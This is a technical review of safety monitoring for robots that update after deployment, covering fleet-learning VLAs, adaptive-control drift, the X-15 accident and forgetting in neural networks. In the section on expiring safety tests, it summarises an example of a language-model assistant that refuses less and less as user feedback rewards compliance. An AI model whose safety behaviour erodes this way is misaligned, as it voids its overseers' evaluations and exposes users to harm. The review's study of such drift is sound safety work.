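# Detecting unsafe adaptation and model degradation in robots that update after deployment

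## How robots keep learning after deployment

A robot that learns after deployment changes its behaviour while it works and keeps the changes. A conventional industrial robot runs a program that an engineer has written and tested, and the program stays the same until an engineer rewrites it. Researchers give up that stability because robots in shops, homes and workshops meet objects, layouts and rare failures that no training data covers. Robots that learn on the job are also starting to be used outside the laboratory. According to Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026), a trade report drawn from a company release, workers can correct the start-up's robots on the spot, and the robots already tend 3D printers overnight and help take apart used hard drives.

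In most such systems, the part that learns is the *policy*, which turns sensor readings and any instructions into actions. Many recent policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. An *update* is any retained change to the robot's weights, control parameters, memory or written rules. *Adaptation* is the change in behaviour that updates produce, whether good or bad. *Degradation* is adaptation that makes the robot worse on a fixed measure of safety or performance. The measure has to stay fixed because the same update can improve one measure and worsen another. For example, a robot that learns to work faster by passing closer to people increases its output but reduces its clearance.

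### One turn of the loop

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, ran the whole loop on 16 physical two-armed robots that shared one vision-language-action (VLA) model. Four robots restocked grocery shelves, freezers and coolers. The other 12 did longer jobs, with three robots assigned to each: brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes.

The loop begins with an episode, which is one attempt at a task from start to finish. A human operator can take over the robot's arms partway through if the attempt goes wrong. The episode is then labeled with a *reward*, the number that learning is meant to increase, which is 1 if the episode ended in success and 0 if it did not. Even several minutes of making tea receive only this one number. The robot then uploads its recording to a store that the whole fleet shares. Training draws about half its examples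 from that store and half from 652.5 hours of older material made up of human demonstrations, attempts by earlier policies, and sessions in which people deliberately explored failures.

To turn these recordings into a better policy, the system trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how likely a given movement is to lead to success. The training program then shifts the policy towards movements that the critic rates highly. Its target is

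π*(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

Here s is what the robot senses together with its instruction, a is a one-second run of movements, Q is the critic's estimate, and λ sets how strongly a high Q raises the probability of those movements. π₀ is a frozen copy of the policy after it learned to imitate human demonstrations. Movements that π₀ would hardly ever make stay rare unless their Q is very high. This keeps the robot's behaviour close to the demonstrations, but the formula has no term for people, forces or clearances.

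Every 50 training steps, the central computer sends the new policy to all the robots, and each robot loads it before its next episode. In an eight-hour run, a finished episode took a median of 41 seconds to become available for training, and a new policy took a median of 38 seconds to reach a robot. One robot's experience can therefore reach the other fifteen in under a minute and a half, excluding training time.

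After four hours of this, with about 60 robot-hours of new data, the policy averaged 95% across the eight tasks, compared with 76% for a policy that had only imitated demonstrations. The 95% combines two kinds of score. The grocery tasks were scored by the percentage of episodes completed. The long tasks, which averaged 91%, were scored step by step, with half a point for a step that the robot finished imperfectly or on a second try. An average can also rise when performance on one task gets worse. One of the comparison methods, which learns from operators' corrections, raised the eight-task mean from 76% to 85%, but its tea-making score fell from 64% to 60%, a drop that could be due to chance.

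Wang and colleagues provide little information about safety. They do not report data on collisions, contact forces or near misses, or how often operators had to step in. They describe no test between training and broadcast, and they list as a limitation that the method "does not explicitly model execution safety".

### A larger fleet, and updates that made it worse

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the same idea to up to 96 physical robots and calls the method Collective Experience Learning. The outcome is again binary. An operator labels each episode a success or failure and resets the scene, and the objective is the probability of success. The policy imitates only actions from successful episodes. For each failed episode, the program takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end, finds the ten most similar stretches in successful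 episodes, and samples those more often during training. Every 500 training steps, the system sends new weights to the computers that control the robots.

The hardest of the five tasks was packing a phone, its charger, cable, case and manual into a box and closing the lid. The policy that entered this stage succeeded in 79.2% of trials. After training with 96 robots it succeeded in 98.3%, over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. Smaller fleets, which ran the same method for the same time per robot, did less well:

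| Robots in training | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-packaging success (start: 79.2%) | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

With four robots, the loop degraded performance to 50.8%, a drop too large to be luck at this number of trials. The drop to 70.8% with eight robots could be partly luck. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet collects too few kinds of success to cover the failures it meets. Larger fleets also collected more data in total, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of robots from that of the amount of experience. The four-robot run had the same objective and learning rule as the successful one, and evaluation on separate robots revealed the degradation.

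The scoring rules for those trials give objects some protection but don't cover people. Pushing the vase more than two centimetres fails a flower-arranging trial, and poking the table fails a stool-assembly trial. But a robot that packs the phone correctly gets the same score whether it keeps its distance from an operator or swings an elbow close to one. The paper records that operators "monitored robot safety" during the 96-robot run, but not what they saw, and it doesn't describe any check on new weights before the robots act on them.

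### Four things that can change

Both fleets change *network weights*, the numbers that determine what a neural network computes. During deployment, Wang and colleagues update only the part of the network that produces movements and keep the part that interprets images and text fixed. Even so, an engineer cannot tell from the new weights what the robot will do differently.

*Control parameters* are the settings of a controller, the fast, low-level routine that makes a joint or a control surface follow a commanded motion. They set, for example, how hard a motor pushes for each degree of error. An adaptive controller retunes these values as it runs, and aircraft designers were using such controllers decades before anyone trained a VLA. Control parameters are few and usually have a physical meaning, so they are easier to log and to bound than weights.

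A robot can also change through *stored experience* while its network stays frozen. The system in *Zeva* (2026) records how the robot's actions affected objects, then retrieves relevant records and feeds them to the fixed policy as extra input. Success rose as records accumulated, in experiments that covered both simulation and real robots. How long such a change lasts depends on what survives a reset. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) classes Zeva's main tests as using information gathered within an episode. Memory that disappears when an episode ends can alter behaviour, but it is not an update, because the robot retains nothing.

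*Written rules* are the newest carrier of what a robot learns. In *Learning from Physical Experience* (2026), general-purpose language models such as GPT-6 Astra control a robot while the models' weights stay fixed. After each interaction, the system adds new evidence to a memory, revises a set of lessons, and includes those lessons in the model's next input. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), an agent practises on simulated two-armed tasks and revises its notes and code. It is instructed to keep only lessons general enough to help with any task. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) contrasts this approach with weight training, stating that a new task "requires rehearsal rather than retraining".

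Where to look for changes in a robot depends on where it stores what it learns. Comparing weight files would not reveal that a robot's written rulebook had doubled overnight. Han and colleagues write that "a frozen foundation model can coexist with a changing deployed learner". Written rules have one advantage over weights, which is that a person can read them and delete a bad one, but how a rule affects the robot's movements may be far from obvious.

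### Why a safety test expires

Safety tests usually assume, without stating it, that the system tested is the same as the system in service. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay about language models from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that learning breaks this assumption. Developers today train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it. The evaluation stays valid because users get the same model, M, that evaluators examined. If the model keeps learning from its users, it becomes M′, then M″, and the report on M no longer describes the model in use.

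Random change alone would make the report stale, but the essay gives two reasons to expect change in an unsafe direction. First, skills and safe habits share the same weights, so learning one thing can overwrite another, which is called forgetting. Second, a learning system adapts to whatever feedback it receives. In the essay's example, a coding assistant's users are happier when it complies, so over thousands of exchanges it refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it.

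Robots already show a mild version of this second effect. The system of Wang and colleagues learned to finish its long tasks an average of 23.75 seconds faster per attempt. Its reward is binary, but the learning rule discounts later success by a factor of 0.9999 per control step, at 30 steps a second. A success three minutes away is therefore worth about 0.58 and one five minutes away about 0.41, so the rule favors finishing sooner. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer hesitations and retries, which may be harmless. They do not report whether the arms also moved faster, and a safety test carried out at the earlier pace could not show whether the faster behavior is safe.

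The argument needs two adjustments before it fits robots. The essay counts only changes to weights and excludes memory because a harmful document can be deleted. Deletion makes the repair easier, but if the robot acts differently with its new notes, the earlier test results no longer apply. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* avoids this problem in its final evaluation by freezing the agent's notes after practice and testing the agent with them. The tested system then matches the one in use as long as the memory stays frozen.

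The essay also predicts that continual learning will leave no natural boundary between versions. Fleet systems do have boundaries, because they send out policies in batches, and each batch could go through an *update gate*, a test that an update must pass before robots may run it. The obstacle is how long the test would take compared with the time between updates. Phone packaging takes two to three minutes, so 120 trials use four to six hours of robot time, not counting scene resets. If the 96-robot system completed its full schedule of 10,000 training steps in a run of seven to eight hours, it would issue a new version roughly every 23 minutes.

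### Counting harm while the robots work

Robots therefore need monitoring in service as well as testing before release. The basic unit of this monitoring is the *incident*, an event that the safety specification forbids, such as striking a person or exceeding a force limit. A *near miss* comes close to an incident by a stated measure, such as clearance. Papers use these terms differently. Yu and colleagues logged 30 "fault incidents" in their 96-robot run, but these were breakdowns such as lost network connections and battery faults, and a robot stopping is not in itself a safety incident.

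A count of incidents means little without the *exposure*, the number of opportunities for harm. Five incidents in that run, which comprised 9,834 episodes and about 660 robot-hours, would have been one per 1,967 episodes, or one per 132 hours. Five incidents in the eight-hour run of Wang and colleagues, which comprised 1,604 episodes, would have been one per 321 episodes, about six times the rate per episode. The unit of exposure also matters, since passes near people may be a better denominator than hours for a robot that spends most of its day alone.

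A monitor that tracks such rates can raise a *false alarm*, which is an alarm when nothing harmful has changed, or it can be slow to detect a harmful change. *Detection delay* is the time, or the number of episodes, between a harmful change and the alarm. Making a given monitor more sensitive generally shortens the delay but adds false alarms, and both problems are worse in a fleet. A monitor that checked every episode and wrongly flagged one harmless episode in a thousand would have produced about ten false alarms in the 96-robot run. That fleet completed 24 episodes a minute outside its lunch break, so a ten-minute delay would have let about 240 more episodes run before the alarm.

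### Changed surroundings or a changed robot

A rise in incidents can have causes other than the updates, such as *drift*, a gradual change in the robot or its surroundings. A robot whose software never changes can become less safe when a shop rearranges its shelves or a warehouse grows more crowded, and its earlier test results then no longer apply. The robot itself can also drift, as when its gripper wears smooth. Updates do not cause this wear, and restoring an earlier version of the policy will not fix it.

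Differences between machines also make failures harder to diagnose. In the 96-robot run, two robots succeeded in most of their episodes while two others failed in most of theirs, although all four shared a policy. Differences in hardware, calibration or workstation could explain this. Someone who saw only the two failing robots' records might easily blame the latest update.

Engineers can begin to separate these causes with a *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the last fully tested version, and a *probe set*, a fixed set of situations in which they test every version. If the current policy does worse than the reference policy on the same probe set, on the same robot and on the same day, the learning is the likely cause, and *rollback*, a return to an earlier version of the software or weights, should help. If both versions now do worse than the reference policy once did, the cause is probably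 the hardware or the test site. If both do as well as ever on the probe set while incidents rise in service, the surroundings may have changed in ways the probe set doesn't cover. These causes can also occur together, because a robot that learns from changed surroundings will change too.

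## Parameter drift in adaptive flight control

Aircraft were among the first machines to retune themselves in use. In the 1950s, engineers wanted autopilots that would work in both the dense air near the ground and the thin air at high altitude, but no single fixed setting suited both. The control parameters these autopilots adjust are often *gains*, which set the size of the correction for a given error. *Parameter drift* is a slow, unintended change in these parameters that sometimes continues past the point where the machine is stable.

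### A gain that never stops rising

Suppose a controller has to hold a position x at zero while a constant force pushes on the machine, as a steady crosswind pushes on an aircraft:

x′ = u + d

u = −kx

k′ = gx²

Here x′ is the rate at which x changes, d is the push, u is the controller's command, k is the gain and g sets the speed of learning. Under the third equation, the gain rises as long as any error remains. This works well without a push, because x decays to zero and the gain levels off.

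With a push, x never reaches zero. At any given gain the machine settles where the command cancels the push, at x = d/k. Putting that into the learning rule gives k′ = gd²/k², and integrating from a small starting gain gives

k³ = 3gd²t

The error keeps shrinking while the gain grows without limit. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) compares this to integrator wind-up. An integrator adds up its input over time, so it turns a small, lasting error into a total that grows without limit.

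In these equations a huge gain does no harm. Real control loops, however, have a delay between sensing and acting, and with a delay of T seconds this loop becomes unstable once kT exceeds π/2. Corrections then arrive so late that they feed the swing they should damp. A delay of 0.1 seconds puts the limit at k = 15.7. With g = d = 1, the loop evolves as follows:

| Time (s) | Gain | Error | Longest delay the loop could tolerate (s) |
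|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 0.069 | 0.109 |
| 1,292 | 15.7 | 0.064 | 0.100 |

The loop loses stability after about 1,290 seconds, when its error is smallest. The oscillations then grow, and because k′ cannot be negative, each swing raises the gain further.

Anyone monitoring only x would have seen steady improvement for 21 minutes while the safety margin, measured here as the delay the loop could tolerate, shrank to zero. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) note that feedback systems with fixed parameters do not show this slow kind of instability. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) shows it in a larger system, where four adapting parameters grow without bound under a persistent disturbance while the controller regulates the output very well. Operators who track only a robot fleet's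 task success could likewise miss a shrinking safety margin.

### Bursts after long quiet

Parameters drift more easily when the machine's work is monotonous. Control engineers call a signal *persistently exciting* if it varies enough within every time window of some fixed length to determine all the parameters. Formally, if φ is the vector of measurements that the parameters multiply, the sum of φφᵀ over each window must be at least αI for some α > 0, where I is the identity matrix. An aircraft in level cruise or an arm repeating one motion may not meet this condition.

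Without persistent excitation, a controller can show *bursting*, in which sudden large errors interrupt long stretches of good behaviour. Anderson analysed the effect in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). In the example that Annaswamy and Fradkov take from that work, each output equals *a* times the previous output plus *b* times the command. The controller has two adjustable parameters, one multiplying the measured output and the other multiplying the target.

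In the simple case a = b = 1 with a constant target of 1, the output stays exactly on target whenever the two parameters are equal, whatever their common value θ. But after a disturbance, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − θ, so the deviation vanishes in one step if θ = 1 but flips sign forever without shrinking if θ = 2. While the output is on target, no measurement can distinguish these two values, so small disturbances can move θ from 1 towards 2. Near 2, the output starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides the varied data needed to readjust the parameters, and the output then stays steady until they drift again. A long record without incidents is therefore weak evidence that such a controller is safe.

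This can happen without noise. Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* analyses a process with a constant term, a, that the designer's model omits. The output settles at its target, y₀, but the parameter estimate is wrong by a/y₀. With a target of 1, an omitted term of 0.9 and a true parameter of 1.5, the estimate is 2.4. That resting point is stable, but Åström's equations imply that it becomes unstable once the omitted term exceeds about 0.95. In his simulation of an unstable case, the output repeatedly moves far from its target and returns.

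More varied commands would help. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite a theorem that everything stays bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a constant times the largest disturbance. To reach that level, someone has to shake the machine on purpose. In 1960 the control theorist Feldbaum described this conflict between probing to learn and being cautious to stay stable as *dual control*.

### What the designer's equations leave out

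The delay in the worked example is a case of *unmodelled dynamics*, which is machine behaviour that the designer's equations omit. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983) that the adaptive algorithms of the time were generally vulnerable to it. They found two operators with infinite gain in the equations governing the algorithms' errors, meaning that a limited input can produce an unlimited response. The constant push above has this effect, since d stays at 1 while k grows without limit.

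In the counterexamples of Rohrs and colleagues, a sinusoidal command at particular frequencies, or a disturbance in the measured output, drives up the controller's gain until it excites fast dynamics that the designer left out of the model. The loop then becomes unstable. Earlier stability proofs were correct but relied on assumptions that real machines violate, such as a known order for the system (roughly, how many variables describe its motion). When a journal published the paper in 1985, its editor noted that it had prompted discussion for years and added a commentary by Åström.

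### Three repairs and their costs

The usual repairs change the learning rule. A *dead zone* stops learning while the error is small. *Leakage*, also called σ-modification, constantly pulls the parameter back towards zero. *Parameter bounds*, which engineers often enforce with a method called projection, forbid values outside a chosen range. In the worked example, each can be set to hold the gain at 10, safely below 15.7:

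| Repair | Change to the rule | Final gain, d = 1 | Final gain, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | No learning while x is within 0.1 of zero | 10 | 20 (unstable) |
| Leakage | k′ = gx² − 0.001k | 10 | 15.9 (unstable) |
| Parameter bound | k may not exceed 10 | 10 | 10 |

The final gains are those that the settled equations predict. In the unstable cases the loop would start to oscillate on the way there.

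*Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) writes the dead zone as a switch that sets the update to zero whenever the error is within a threshold. The designer has to know the largest disturbance in advance and accept a permanent error. If the disturbance doubles and the threshold stays the same, the gain can drift past the stability limit.

Leakage also erodes settings that the machine needs. Suppose the machine is unstable on its own, with x′ = ax + u and a > 0. Leakage then lowers the gain until the error is large enough to stop the gain from falling further, and x settles at a distance √(σa/g) from zero, where σ is the leakage rate. That distance depends on a, which the designer didn't know. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) makes the same criticism in general form, and adds that leakage gives a poor transient response,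 meaning the response before the system settles.

The bound still holds when the push is doubled, although the error doubles to 0.2. But the designer has to choose the bound. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reported experiments on a pressure controller for rockets and found that projection prevented drift, but that there was no well-defined procedure for setting the bound. One suggested method is to run the controller several times without projection and measure how far its parameters drift, but this exposes the machine to the hazard of drift during the tests.

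Theory has since made bounds more trustworthy. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) that projection keeps a one-variable system bounded under any command, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the Rohrs counterexample. But a bounded system can still perform poorly, and all the repairs depend on some knowledge of what the model omits. If the delay in the worked example were 0.2 seconds rather than 0.1, the limit would be 7.85 and all three repairs would fail even with the original push.

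### The X-15 accident

Of the three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft, only X-15-3 had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised each gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability. A component called the gain changer then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Unlike the gain in the worked example, these gains could fall as well as rise.

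The system flew 65 times, starting in December 1961, and NASA considered X-15-3 superior to the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere. However, pilots generally didn't notice when electronic components failed, partly because the gains compensated. They were also uneasy about losing familiar cues, such as the change in trim when the landing gear came down.

The gain changer depended on measuring a small oscillation. In thin air the gains climbed to their maximum because the control surfaces had almost no air to push against. As the aircraft descended, the air thickened and the safe gain fell, but slack in the mechanical linkage could suppress the oscillation, leaving the gain too high until a disturbance took up the slack. Large commands could also saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, so that the gain rose when it needed to fall. NASA records two flights on which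 the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew X-15-3 to 266,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* reports that arcing in an experiment's motor had disturbed the aircraft's electrical system about a minute after launch. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at Mach 5 during the descent. NASA's biography of the pilot, *Michael J. Adams*, says he came out of the spin at 118,000 feet in an inverted dive, with a good chance of pulling out and landing.

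Seven seconds after the spin ended, the MH-96 went into a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The oscillation prevented the gain changer from lowering the pitch gain as the air thickened. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft began to break up under vertical loads of more than 15 g, killing Adams. The gain stayed high while its limit fell, whereas in the worked example the gain climbs past a fixed limit.

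Investigators have agreed more about the controller's role in the breakup than about the events before it. The accident board attributed the loss of heading to distraction, misread instruments and possibly vertigo. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the arcing and on ground controllers who continued the mission despite clear signs of malfunction. They also list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. Adams was supposed to disengage the system when he changed to manual control, and they conclude that doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation. The simpler backup controller was therefore a safeguard only if an overloaded pilot remembered to use it. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call the accident the first and only fatal aerospace flight accident involving a crewed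 vehicle with adaptive flight control.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have done better than the MH-96. They rebuilt the aircraft and the MH-96 in software and, 80 seconds into the flight, cut the effectiveness of one combined pitch and roll surface by 80%. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading and fell into a spin, and the controller's gains showed limit cycling. A 2008 conference paper by the same researchers, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describes an earlier version of the simulation.

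They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller whose stability they could prove under stated assumptions. Its learning rule calculates how much of the error comes from the actuators, the devices that move the control surfaces, reaching their limits. It adapts only to the rest, so the parameters don't drift in response to an error that no setting could remove. Under the same fault, the simulated aircraft recovered and completed its manoeuvre.

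The simulation cannot support the 2008 paper's conclusion that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller. It tested one assumed fault, which the electrical disturbance may or may not have caused. The simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, whereas the real one broke up after recovering.

### Monitoring a network that learned in flight

In 2006 NASA flew a modified F-15, the NF-15B, with a neural network in its adaptive controller. The controller was meant to help an aircraft survive damage or a failed control surface. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, who flew and engineered the aircraft, describe the network as software that stores the aircraft's measured responses and uses them to alter the control gains. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth reports on flights in which the system had to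 adapt to an aircraft made less stable in pitch.

A network that changes in flight can't be fully tested beforehand, so researchers also built monitors to run alongside it. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* describes three:

- A novelty detector learns a boundary around normal data and flags points outside it. It uses the size and duration of a departure to separate passing transients from failures.
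- A stability check tracks a *Lyapunov function*, a single number, comparable to stored energy, that should fall as a stable system settles. If it keeps rising, the learning may be diverging.
- A confidence measure, the validity index, accompanies each output of the network and indicates how far to trust it.

In tests on the F-15 system, the novelty detector filtered out transients and detected failures, and the researchers judged that the other monitors gave enough evidence to help validate the network. Related case studies used a high-fidelity simulator. But sudden failures are easier to detect than slow drift. In the worked example, a novelty detector that monitored only x would probably not raise an alarm until the oscillation began, because a shrinking error looks normal.

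A Lyapunov function that includes the gain would work better, such as V = x² + (k − k*)²/g, where k* is the gain at which engineers last tested the system. If k* is 10, V starts to rise after about 333 seconds, 16 minutes before the loop becomes unstable. But V would also rise if damage to the aircraft made a higher gain necessary, so the alarm can show that the gain has moved away from its tested value, but not whether the change is harmful.

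The method is harder to apply to a large network, whose individual weights have no obvious safe values. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that most provably stable designs with multilayer networks adjust only the outer layer, because convergence is very difficult to prove when the inner layers change too. They also warn that when a neural controller has been trained until it performs well and the machine then changes unexpectedly, the control loop is "highly prone to the bursting phenomenon". In 2021 they listed the analysis of such loops as an open problem.

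## Forgetting and loss of the ability to learn

The X-15's controller adjusted a few gains, and engineers knew what each one did. A VLA has billions of weights, many of them shared between tasks. Repeated updates can damage such a network in two ways. *Catastrophic forgetting* is a sharp fall in performance on old tasks after training on new ones. *Loss of plasticity* is a decline in the network's ability to learn anything new.

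### How a new task overwrites an old one

Suppose a robot sets its grip force, in newtons, with a network of only two weights:

force = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose a robot's gripper applies a force of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ newtons, where x₁ is 1 whenever it holds something and x₂ is 1 only if the object is fragile. The robot first learns to hold a cup, which needs 2 newtons, by setting both weights to 1. It then learns to hold a heavy box, which needs 5 newtons. *Gradient descent*, the standard way to train a network, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the current error. The box is not fragile, so w₂ has no effect and stays at 1, while w₁ rises to 5. The gripper now holds the box correctly but squeezes the cup with 6 newtons instead of 2.

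Two weights are enough for both tasks, since w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −3 give the right force for each. Training misses this solution because the box examples contain no information about the cup. *Experience replay* supplies that information by mixing stored examples of old tasks into the new training, which here would lead to the right weights.

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) keeps no old examples during later training. Instead, it adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered before:

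L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ is its estimated importance to the old task, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Both weights were equally important to the cup task. If λ and both importances are 1, and L_new is half the squared error, training stops at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1. The robot then applies 3 newtons to the box and 4 to the cup, and both forces are wrong. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it discourages the paired change that would have satisfied both tasks.

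### Measuring the loss

The usual measure of forgetting is *backward transfer* (BWT), the average change in the score on each old task since the robot learned it. If c(j, k) is the score on task j after training on the first k tasks, then

BWT = [1/(k − 1)] · Σ [c(j, k) − c(j, j)], summed over j = 1 to k − 1

A robot that learns three tasks in order might score as follows:

| | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
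|---|---|---|---|
| Score on task 1 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Score on task 2 | – | 80 | 70 |
| Score on task 3 | – | – | 95 |

Its backward transfer is ½[(30 − 90) + (70 − 80)] = −35. Many studies reverse the sign and report *negative backward transfer*, so a positive number means forgetting. Some also average over all later checkpoints, not just the last. This method gives 27.5 for the same robot, because task 1 lost 45 points on average and task 2 lost 10. Small differences between studies may therefore come from the formula.

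### The dispute over VLAs

In 2026, researchers reported apparently opposite results for VLAs. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train simulated robots on sequences of manipulation tasks. The robots learned from their own attempts, were rewarded for success, and did not revisit earlier tasks. Forgetting was 0.3, 1.0 and −2.4 percentage points on three sets of tasks, where the negative figure means that performance on old tasks improved. Forgetting stayed below 2 points when the researchers varied the cameras, lighting, robot position, task order, simulator and model.

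Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, found severe forgetting on physical robots. They taught a VLA five one-armed tasks in sequence, including stacking bowls and folding a towel, and in a separate run five two-armed tasks. They used *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the network learns to imitate human demonstrations, here 300 to 500 per task. They scored each task from 0 to 100, with partial credit for each completed step. The first four one-armed tasks averaged 99 when the robot had just learned them and 18 at the end, a backward transfer of −81.0. Backward transfer on the two-armed tasks was −68.6. By the end, the robot scored zero at hanging up a cup, failing even to grasp it.

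These two studies differ in algorithm, data and test, but two others help separate the causes. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning in simulation, with and without replay. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, taught a physical arm four tasks, including pulling a drawer and hanging a decorative knot, and replayed five old demonstrations per task. In their method, the policy proposes movements for recorded scenes and earns reward for matching the demonstrator's. This resembles reinforcement learning, but the robot doesn't try these movements during training.

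| Study | Robots | Training | Points forgotten without replay | Points forgotten with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, one task set | Simulated | Reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Hu and colleagues, same task set | Simulated | Supervised | 78.7 | – |
| *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* | Simulated | Supervised | 56 to 76 | −7 to 8 |
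| Zhu and colleagues | Physical | Supervised | 69 to 81 | −1.9 to −1.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Physical | Supervised | – | 18.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Physical | Reward for matching demonstrations | – | 6.1 |

The training algorithm explains most of the difference. When Hu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same simulated tasks, forgetting rose from 0.3 to 78.7 points, close to the worst result on physical robots. They argue that supervised fine-tuning makes the policy more likely to do whatever the demonstrator did, even if the policy would almost never have done it before. Reinforcement learning reweights movements that the policy already makes, so behaviour shifts gradually.

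Reinforcement learning was not enough by itself, however. The main experiments of Hu and colleagues also used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and learns an addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

B and A are two thin matrices with far fewer entries than W₀. Training all the weights instead raised forgetting to 40.9 points. Replacing the VLA with a network of 12 million weights gave 11.4 points, but that figure is low only because the small network had little success left to lose, averaging 13% at the end. In the VLA, the new task's gradients mostly pointed in directions that barely affected earlier knowledge. An index of interference with that knowledge was 0.02 for the VLA and 0.16 for the small network.

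The low forgetting that Hu and colleagues found may not carry over to entirely new skills. Before the training sequence began, their policies already succeeded in 56% to 83% of attempts on average, depending on the task set, so they were improving skills they partly had. A robot rewarded only for success can't learn from a task at which it never succeeds.

Zhu and colleagues also object that the tasks in the simulated studies resemble one another, that the benchmarks may have been in the models' pretraining data, and that some studies scale the robot's commands using statistics from tasks it has not yet encountered. The simulated replay study partly addresses the pretraining objection. It also trained a VLA starting from a vision-language model that had not been trained on robot data, and with replay, average forgetting was only 1.6 points.

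The use of physical robots explains little of the gap in forgetting. Zhu and colleagues conclude that VLAs forget more on physical robots than earlier simulations suggested, but the simulated study's near-zero figures came from runs with replay. In its runs without replay, the models forgot almost as much as those in Zhu and colleagues' study. None of the four studies tested physical robots that learn a sequence of tasks from their own attempts without replay. Hu and colleagues leave physical robots to future work.

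### How much replay is enough

Replay can work with very little stored data. When Zhu and colleagues' physical robot kept one complete demonstration of each old task, the smallest amount they tested, backward transfer improved from −81.0 to −8.95. In the simulated study, replaying a nominally similar amount, 0.2% of the data, still left near-complete forgetting, but that data consisted of ten isolated moments per task rather than a complete demonstration.

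How often training draws on the store also matters. Backward transfer was −21.1 when one training batch in 20 came from old tasks, and +1.5 when one in five did. At one in two, old tasks improved further but the robot learned new ones less well. The best proportion also depends on the tasks. When Zhu and colleagues alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks, one in five no longer protected the two-armed skills. They suggest that one-armed training teaches the network to suppress the idle arm. Replaying more old examples and favouring two-armed ones brought the average backward transfer to −2.7.

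Wang and colleagues also replayed older material when training their 16-robot fleet, and they kept the image-and-text part of the network frozen. In the simulated replay study, changes to that part caused more of the forgetting than changes to the part that produces movements.

A forgotten skill may also be easy to restore. In the same study, a VLA regained its peak performance on a lost task in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while a small network needed 33% to 187%. Retraining could be quick once someone notices the loss, but until then the robot performs the forgotten task badly.

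### Networks that stop learning

A network can lose its plasticity, or ability to learn, without any new task. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gave the first systematic demonstration of plasticity loss in modern networks, although psychologists had reported the effect around 2000. In one experiment, an image classifier learned to tell apart one pair of categories after another. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair it learned no better than a network with no hidden layers.

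They also used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to walk forwards. After every 2 million time steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor to a random value between 0.02 and 2.00, so it had to learn to walk again. The ant walked well until the first change and did worse after each later change.

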